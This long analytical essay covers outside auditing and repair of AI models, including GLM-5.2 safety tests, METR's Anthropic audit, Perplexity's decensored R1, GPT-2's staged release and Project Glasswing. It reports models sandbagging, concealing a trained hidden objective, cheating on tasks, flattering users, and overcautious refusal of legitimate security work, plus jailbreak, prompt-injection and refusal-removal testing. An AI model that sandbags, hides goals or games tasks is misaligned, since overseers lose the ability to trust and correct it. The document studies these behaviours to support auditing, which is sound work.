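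Motivated readers are easier to find than they were in 2012, since AI can now do much of the reading. In PHP's case, though, the AI was reading source code. An auditor can also use AI to write thousands of test prompts for a model and judge the answers. This requires only an ordinary account, so AI helps people audit closed models nearly as much as open ones. But it won't help much with a closed model if the developer bans accounts that send suspicious prompts, because a serious audit is bound to send them.

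The company that trained a model normally maintains it. A software maintainer can read an outsider's ten-line change before accepting it. Someone who retrains a model to remove a fault can offer only new weights or the retraining examples, and the company has to test the whole model again to learn what else changed. PHP's team struggled to choose between fixes even though it understood their drawbacks, whereas a model developer often doesn't know the drawbacks until after the change. Jia Tan's method would be harder to use on a model, since companies don't usually let volunteers edit their official weights, but anyone can post an altered copy of an open model and describe it as an improvement.

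Delivering fixes is the weakest point. Many operating systems check for updates automatically, and visitors can often see which version of PHP a server runs, which lets Censys count the machines that still need the fix. A downloaded model has no such channel, and nobody can scan the internet to count the old copies running on private machines. Even with an update channel, about half the servers that Graham first counted were still vulnerable to Heartbleed after two months, and their owners, unlike people who misuse a model, had good reason to want the fix.

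CrowdSec put a filter in front of its customers' websites nearly four hours before PHP's fix came out. An AI developer can similarly put a classifier in front of a model that it can't repair quickly, but with open weights, each host has to add the classifier separately.

### Tests that nobody else would run

Defenders of open weights can grant all of this and still argue that publication allows tests that would not otherwise happen. The PHP audit of 2024 supports their argument, because Quarkslab's auditors were competent and had permission to look, but their contract named one server setup and the worst effect appeared on another. A model developer who invites auditors also decides, at least in part, what they examine and for how long, whereas outsiders who have the weights aren't bound by an agreed scope. A hospital can test a model on patient records that it could never send to an outside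 company, and a researcher can remove the trained refusals to see what the model can do without them.

The analogy with open-source software is a good argument about finding flaws, but not about repairing the copies that other people run. It also can't show whether outsiders have found faults in models that only the weights could reveal.

Because nobody can recall published weights, auditors can also retest them years after release. After PHP2Shell became public, Kirov repeated his old test on the exact 2024 version of PHP to find out how close his team had come. Researchers can likewise return to an open-weight model with methods that did not exist when it was released. If the developer of a closed model has retired a version, outsiders can't retest it unless the developer agrees to bring it back.

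## Auditing and repairing models from outside: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude

An auditor with an ordinary account can send a model thousands of prompts and read the answers. A single harmful answer proves that the model can produce it, but even thousands of prompts can miss harmful behavior, because some other prompt might have triggered it or because the model might behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Publishing weights makes models safer through outside scrutiny only if auditors who have the weights find things that auditors with an account would miss.

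Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break a safeguard, look for traces of a behaviour in the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information that isn't in the weights, such as the training data and the developer's own test results.

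| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Show that the model gives harmful or false answers | Whether other prompts would get worse ones, and whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it |
| Account with visible reasoning or with filters switched off | Test the model apart from its filters, and look for signs that it is holding back | Whether the written reasoning matches what produces the answer |
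| Weights | Remove refusals, fine-tune the model, study its internal activity, and repeat a test years later | How the model acquired a behaviour, and what the developer does with unreleased models |
| Staff, training data and internal records | Check the developer's claims and trace causes | Whether the developer has shown the auditor everything that matters |

Two later experiments tested how much the extra access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated scoring system in its training would rate highly, and to conceal this. They asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

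Four teams are a small sample, and the winners got much of their evidence by searching the training data. Most open-weight developers don't release that data, so someone who downloads Kimi K3 has more access than the losing team had but less than the winners.

The Model Transparency team at the British AI Security Institute (AISI) studied sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one group of researchers train five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second group try to identify the sandbaggers. The second group could not identify them from their answers alone, because they imitated a weaker model too well. Measuring internal activity was more promising but unreliable. Fine-tuning worked best at recovering the hidden ability. After training on one correct demonstration of the task, the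 sandbaggers performed at full strength. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

An auditor with only an ordinary account could not have produced that result. Publishing the weights isn't strictly necessary, since a developer can let an auditor fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, but the auditor then needs the developer's permission.

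Closed developers have granted some requests of this kind. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, use GPT-5's written reasoning in an audit before the model's release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of that reasoning helped show that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging and uncovered many cases of cheating on tasks. A year later, when METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

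### What the weights added to the tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded them, ran the model on servers it rented and published the results about three weeks later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of release.

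CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to compare models that had taken different tests. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). On the scale CAISI reports, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better would solve it about 91 percent of the time. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar gap of four to seven months.

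One of the cyber tests gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 reached 41 percent, and Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had restricted to vetted users, reached 57 percent.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test that involved rewriting programs in another language. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so a private test is a better check on their claims than a public one.

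CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous work. The model refused most of 30 requests whose malicious purpose was obvious. Public jailbreaks did little to change this, and often made the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten of the browser flaws and asked it to build attacks, it never refused. The second result matters more, because a criminal can leave their purpose out of the request. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

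GLM-5.2 did better in some tests. CAISI tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, refusing none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is compatible with CAISI's results if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's browser attacks more than its openly malicious requests. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both fields.

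SaferAI reportedly used a public interface, so it could have run the same test if Z.ai had never published the weights. CAISI used the weights but didn't examine the model's internal activity or test a copy with its trained refusals removed. It described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. So neither test found a fault that only white-box access could reveal.

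Because the weights were public, CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission and without showing the company its private questions. It also tested the model as someone running a private copy would use it, without any filters that Z.ai might have on its own servers. The security company Irregular likewise ran its own copy for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested the model on tasks ranging from short exercises to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

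This kind of independence is expensive. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, and CAISI ran a version that stores each in one byte. Storing the weights alone takes six of Nvidia's H200 processors, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and processing prompts takes additional memory.

SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7, a closed model, is the best argument here for open weights. The model refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish measuring its capabilities. The refusals reflect well on the safeguard, but an auditor can't tell from them how dangerous the model would be if someone got past it. CAISI avoided this problem because it could test closed American models with their outer filters switched off, an option that a small nonprofit may not be offered.

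Even so, black-box testing can reveal a lot about closed models. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work for many different harmful requests) for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Access to a model's weights would not help answer some questions. In the autumn of 2026, METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If it is, each model helps build the next, and the company and its regulators may have less time to prepare than past progress suggests.

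METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The records included scores for unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

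METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

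The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anyone with access to the released models could have attempted some version of that measurement, but explaining the acceleration required the company's records. Lorica reports that METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. An outsider could not have learned from downloading every Claude model how many people Anthropic employed, how they used AI or how much computing power they had.

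The public cannot check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster could help competitors speed up their own, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

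METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than they usually learn about a company's internal reports. But METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would have been most useful for that evidence.

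The audit exposed a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it had told the public. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was literally correct on that figure, but "about two" would have been more informative.

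The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for AI-accelerated progress as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July.

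METR (2026) had also found in May that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small survey of its own staff about how they used its models. Access to the weights would have let METR test the models, but it would not have revealed the weakness in the survey.

### Perplexity's patch for DeepSeek-R1

Advocates of open weights also say that outsiders can repair the faults they find. The best-known attempt involved DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights were released in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone change and republish them. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. When the American search company Perplexity asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1's answer left out the share price and repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan.

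Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its own products, so it retrained the model and published the result in February 2025 as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to its announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776*, experts first listed about 300 censored topics. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier that recognised these topics in several languages, then searched its customers' questions, with their permission, and found about 40,000 prompts. The hard part was obtaining accurate answers with sound reasoning, both of which R1 learns from.

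Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 further prompts, and both people and AI systems judged whether it evaded the questions. Perplexity reported that the censorship was gone and that scores in mathematics and general reasoning had barely changed. Checking those scores was sensible because retraining can damage unrelated abilities.

Perplexity published the repaired weights, so other people could check the repair. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They wrote the start of the model's answer and let it continue, which can draw out topics it has learned to avoid. The repair held, but when they quantised the model, rounding its weights to save memory, some of the refusals in line with Chinese government policy came back.

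Many people quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware. A repair can therefore pass its tests at the company that made it and partly fail on a user's machine. Rager and colleagues could discover this only because they had the weights and could quantise them. Their finding is a success for public auditing, and it also shows that the first public patch was less complete than it seemed.

A patch also fixes only the faults its makers know about. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote worse code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive in China. Its researchers ran the model themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's servers would not affect the answers. With neutral requests, about 19 percent of the programs had serious security holes. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 percent. They suspected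 an accidental side effect of R1's political training rather than sabotage.

Perplexity had finished R1 1776 nine months earlier and had no reason to test for the coding problem. Retraining the model to discuss Tibet might have fixed that problem too, but testing whether the model evades questions would not show whether it had. Someone who installed R1 1776 in 2025 to avoid Chinese political influence could not assume that its code was free of that influence.

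DeepSeek did not adopt the repair. It released an updated R1 in May 2025, and a pseudonymous developer called xlr8harder, who tests how models handle contentious speech, found it the most censored DeepSeek model yet on criticism of the Chinese government. Users then had to choose between a newer model with the censorship and an older one without it. Perplexity could have retrained the new version too, but it would have had to do so again every time DeepSeek improved its model. Maintainers of altered open-source programs have the same problem, but they can often copy a few changed lines of code into the next version, which Perplexity could not do with a retrained model.

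Nobody knows how many people still run the original R1. Download counts don't help much, since one download may serve a million customers or sit unused on a disk.

Calling R1 1776 a patch also assumes that R1's evasions were a fault. Perplexity thought they were, but for DeepSeek they were a way to comply with Chinese law. Open weights let people change a model to meet their own standards, however bad those standards are. Perplexity trained R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid, and someone who wants help with a poison can do much the same.

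### A repair before release

Repair can be much easier when the developer still holds the only copy of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model, including two that an ordinary customer would not have seen, one with the outer biological classifiers switched off and another with no biological safeguards.

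SecureBio asked the version without classifiers for help evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. It rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models in the same test. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The new version refused every request in the test with the classifiers still off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

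Every version with the full safeguards had refused from the beginning, so customers would probably not have noticed the weakness. SecureBio found it because OpenAI let it test the model with the outer layer of safeguards removed. An auditor can do this to any open-weight model without asking permission. But SecureBio's finding led to a change that reached every user, because there were no earlier public copies to replace.

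A closed developer can also repair a model that is already in use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Casper and colleagues give the earlier example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outsiders using ordinary accounts found that the updated model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Only OpenAI could fix this, and it went back to the previous version.

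### Who pays, and who has to act

American taxpayers fund CAISI. Perplexity paid for R1 1776 because it wanted to sell a search service that used the model. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn audit, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. It asks for donations on its website instead. Hardly anyone is paid to examine an open-weight model simply because the public uses it, much as hardly anyone was paid to review OpenSSL's code before Heartbleed.

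Refusing a fee doesn't make an auditor fully independent of a closed developer, since the developer can still decline to invite the auditor back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic was working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors. But if a company can choose its auditors and redact their evidence, the public depends on the auditors being willing to quit and explain why.

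The auditors of GLM-5.2 had no such problem with Z.ai, but they had less influence over it. CAISI published its findings three weeks after the weights became public, and it has no power to order a change. The Next Web reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model and did not answer a journalist's questions about it. The White House's voluntary reviews leave out open models, and a European order to Z.ai would not reach copies already downloaded.

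Companies that host GLM-5.2 for others can add safeguards without waiting for Z.ai. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host can run it in front of GLM-5.2 to protect all of its customers' services at once, though this does not cover privately run copies.

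## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released in four stages

OpenAI gave outside testers three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. In 2019 the company took nine months to release GPT-2, a far weaker model that could do little more than continue a piece of text. This was the first prominent staged release of a language model, and enough time has passed to see whether the harms OpenAI feared occurred.

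OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, which it collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The model could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many.

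### The decision to hold it back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with a paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

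In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI called its release decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people often remember OpenAI using it.

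The company also wanted to set a precedent. Biologists and security researchers had long argued about which findings were safe to publish, while AI researchers usually published everything. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, helped write the announcement, as did Dario Amodei. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalled that OpenAI's researchers had seen performance improve steadily as they made the model larger, so they were already thinking about GPT-2's successors.

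Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the company in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. Someone had recently flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which were detected because their format was nearly identical. GPT-2 could have worded each one differently. Zelikman expected a public copy of the model within months whatever OpenAI did, but he still thought it useful to debate release over a model that could do only limited damage.

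In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It had no plan for four stages at that point, and adopted staged release in May.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the published model | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes |
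| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release so far, and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

At each stage, OpenAI released another set of weights that it could not take back. It used the time between stages to study the models and let other people prepare, rather than to fix the models.

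### What the partners found

OpenAI shared the larger models privately with four research groups. A team at Cornell studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and others at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect its output.

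In one group of readers in the Cornell study, 72 percent judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the samples from the model's output, because a real disinformation operation would probably do the same. The result therefore reflects a person and a model working together. It doesn't show how much work the model saved, and that saving matters because propagandists could already write convincing lies by hand.

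Cornell researchers later compared the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to publish the full model.

This is a small example of the "boiling frog" problem, because OpenAI had itself raised the baseline by publishing the 774-million-parameter model in August. Measured from the May release, the increase was 0.84 points, more than four times the 0.19 points OpenAI considered in November.

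The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models produced propaganda for each ideology. The experiment showed that extremists could do the same, but it did not show that any had done so.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 1 percent of them machine-written, and a detector misjudges 5 percent of each kind. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts will be written by people. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, only about one in eleven will be.

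OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies and a convincing fake article could easily have gone unnoticed. The company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### The replications

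Meanwhile, other groups were building their own versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2.

Copying the model was not easy. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, trained a model of the same size on hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's. Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. After OpenAI helped him evaluate his model, Leahy reported in *Addendum* that it scored 109.47 on a test of predicting a word from a long passage, while GPT-2 scored 8.63. He thought his model probably wrote less well than even the smallest GPT-2.

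Leahy decided not to publish his weights after discussing the question with others. He worried that someone could use them as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing them would undermine his argument for caution.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice and published the weights of a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August, more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They had never worked on language models before, and they trained the copy with about $50,000 worth of computing power that Google provided. It had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they started from the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's makers were holding back their own largest model, but their code helped someone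 else build a large one.

The students also had to recreate OpenAI's unpublished training data, and they shared the result. In 2023 people were still downloading that dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

### Did secrecy slow the defenders?

Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Large language models were the best available tools for recognising text written by the same models, so anyone building a detector needed one.

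OpenAI's results partly support this. Its detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on text from larger models. But in May it had published around 250,000 samples for each model and setting, including the full model, so outsiders could train detectors on the full model's writing without having the model.

The samples couldn't fully replace the model, because detection depended heavily on the generation settings and fine-tuning made the text harder to recognise. Researchers outside the four partnerships couldn't generate samples from the full model with other settings, or fine-tune it to see how badly their detectors failed.

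Still, withholding the full model was probably not the main obstacle to detecting its text. OpenAI had the model throughout, yet its detector fell far short of the accuracy the company thought necessary. Nobody measured how much faster outsiders would have progressed with earlier access.

OpenAI told its critics that "coordination is difficult, but possible". The makers of Grover and the company Hugging Face had decided to hold back their larger models. OpenAI also admitted that it was often hard to find the right person to talk to at other organisations, and that these conversations involved confidential work. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success.

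Grover and Hugging Face are examples of developers agreeing to wait. But one capable group that disagrees is enough to put a comparable model online, and in this case two students did. Clark came to suspect that the delay had encouraged copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer if OpenAI had published GPT-2 at once. That is a guess, but it counts against a decision he helped make, and the Brown students' title, with its "you can too", fits it.

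By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI completed its plan anyway, saying it wanted to give the field an example of a full staged release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported the last stage.

### What the outcome can teach

The lack of visible misuse in November fits two explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, in which case the delay was unnecessary. Or the delay may have worked by keeping the best version from bad actors while other people learned what to expect.

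Later events favour the first explanation. If withholding the full model had been preventing a wave of fake text, the wave should have come once anyone could download the model. Clark wrote in 2024 that everything on OpenAI's list of feared uses had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that the harm so far had been smaller than OpenAI expected. There is little evidence for the alternative explanation that the warnings of 2019 made people more sceptical of what they read, and the detectors were too inaccurate to explain why no wave followed the release.

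OpenAI also misjudged who would misuse the model. Clark says that it had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with it, when few groups had comparable skills. Widespread abuse came only after simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let anyone use a model. The most disruptive use was producing low-grade content to make money online, which was not on OpenAI's list. ChatGPT is a closed product, so keeping weights private does little to stop this kind of misuse unless the developer also monitors how customers use the service.

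Delaying a release becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. On average, the cost halved every eight months, and at that rate it more than halved during the nine-month staged release.

The staged release may have mattered more as a precedent than as a delay. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that later developers would see it as an option. Clark made a similar defence at the time, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle dangerous research and that OpenAI was creating one.

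Stanford researchers discussed GPT-2's release in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They recommended independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party choosing who gets early access. OpenAI had chosen its own partners, and auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

For several years, developers mostly added safeguards to their models before release instead of releasing them in stages, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Staged release returned in 2026, when Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos only to vetted defenders and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus treats GPT-2 as an earlier example of the same publicity routine.

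GPT-2 is a reason to ask for evidence when a company calls its model dangerous. As Clark admits, OpenAI tested how convincing GPT-2's fake news was but ran no experiments on impersonation. Anthropic, by contrast, could point to thousands of software vulnerabilities. The harms also differ, because a programmer who learns of a security hole can close it before attackers get the same model, but nobody could stop the public from believing fake articles. A nine-month delay might therefore help the people defending a browser much more than it helped readers of fake news.

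## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: vetted defenders first

Anthropic gave software defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security holes and writing exploits, which are programs that use a hole to break in. Anthropic kept the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to repair important software before other companies built something similar.

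Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them used Mythos through hosted services and never received the weights. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

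By the launch, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) looked up the OpenBSD fix and found that it added a line to code that was indeed 27 years old.

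Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which its models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The older Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the test. Willison thought Anthropic's caution was justified this time, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to get attention.

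Anthropic then widened access in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, a guarded model of the Mythos class (Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5) |
| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product | Scans by Mythos 5, without direct access to the model |
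| 6 October | Security professionals who apply | Mythos 5.1, with restrictions that depend on their work |
| 9 November | Cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply | Mythos 5.2 |

American export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

A week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release. Such safeguards must be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Anthropic largely gave up on precision with Fable 5, which passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that this would also affect some legitimate security work.

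### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

While the partners searched their own code, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its 22 May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives figures for the flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity.

| Flaws as of 22 May | Number | Share of an earlier step | Who judged the severity |
|---|---|---|---|
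| Suspected | 6,202 | | Mythos Preview |
| Assessed so far | 1,752 | 28% of suspected | Mythos Preview |
| Valid | 1,587 | 91% of assessed | Mythos Preview |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of assessed | Outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Not a subset of the confirmed flaws | Maintainers or outside firms where possible, otherwise Claude |
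| Patched | 75 | 14% of reported | As for reported flaws |

Six outside security firms did nearly all of the assessments. They tried to reproduce each reported flaw and rated its severity again. About one in eleven was not real, and almost a third of the real ones were less serious than Mythos Preview had estimated.

Dividing 530 by 1,094 doesn't give the share of confirmed flaws that reached maintainers, because the two numbers rest on partly different assessments. Some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a check, so Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unvetted flaws, 175 of which Mythos Preview rated as high or critical. Anthropic used Claude's ratings for flaws like these when it estimated the 530. It also had 827 confirmed flaws still to report, and 530 plus 827 is 1,357, more than the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed as high or critical.

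Nobody had yet assessed most of the 6,202 suspected flaws, so it would also be unfair to compare the 75 patches with that total. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the suspected flaws, or 62.4 percent, to prove both real and serious. This estimate assumes the unassessed flaws resemble the assessed ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the final share will be lower.

### Why repair became the bottleneck

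Anthropic can find more flaws by running more copies of a model, but someone still has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists and explain the problem to the maintainer. The maintainer then has to fix it without breaking anything else. Fixing the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

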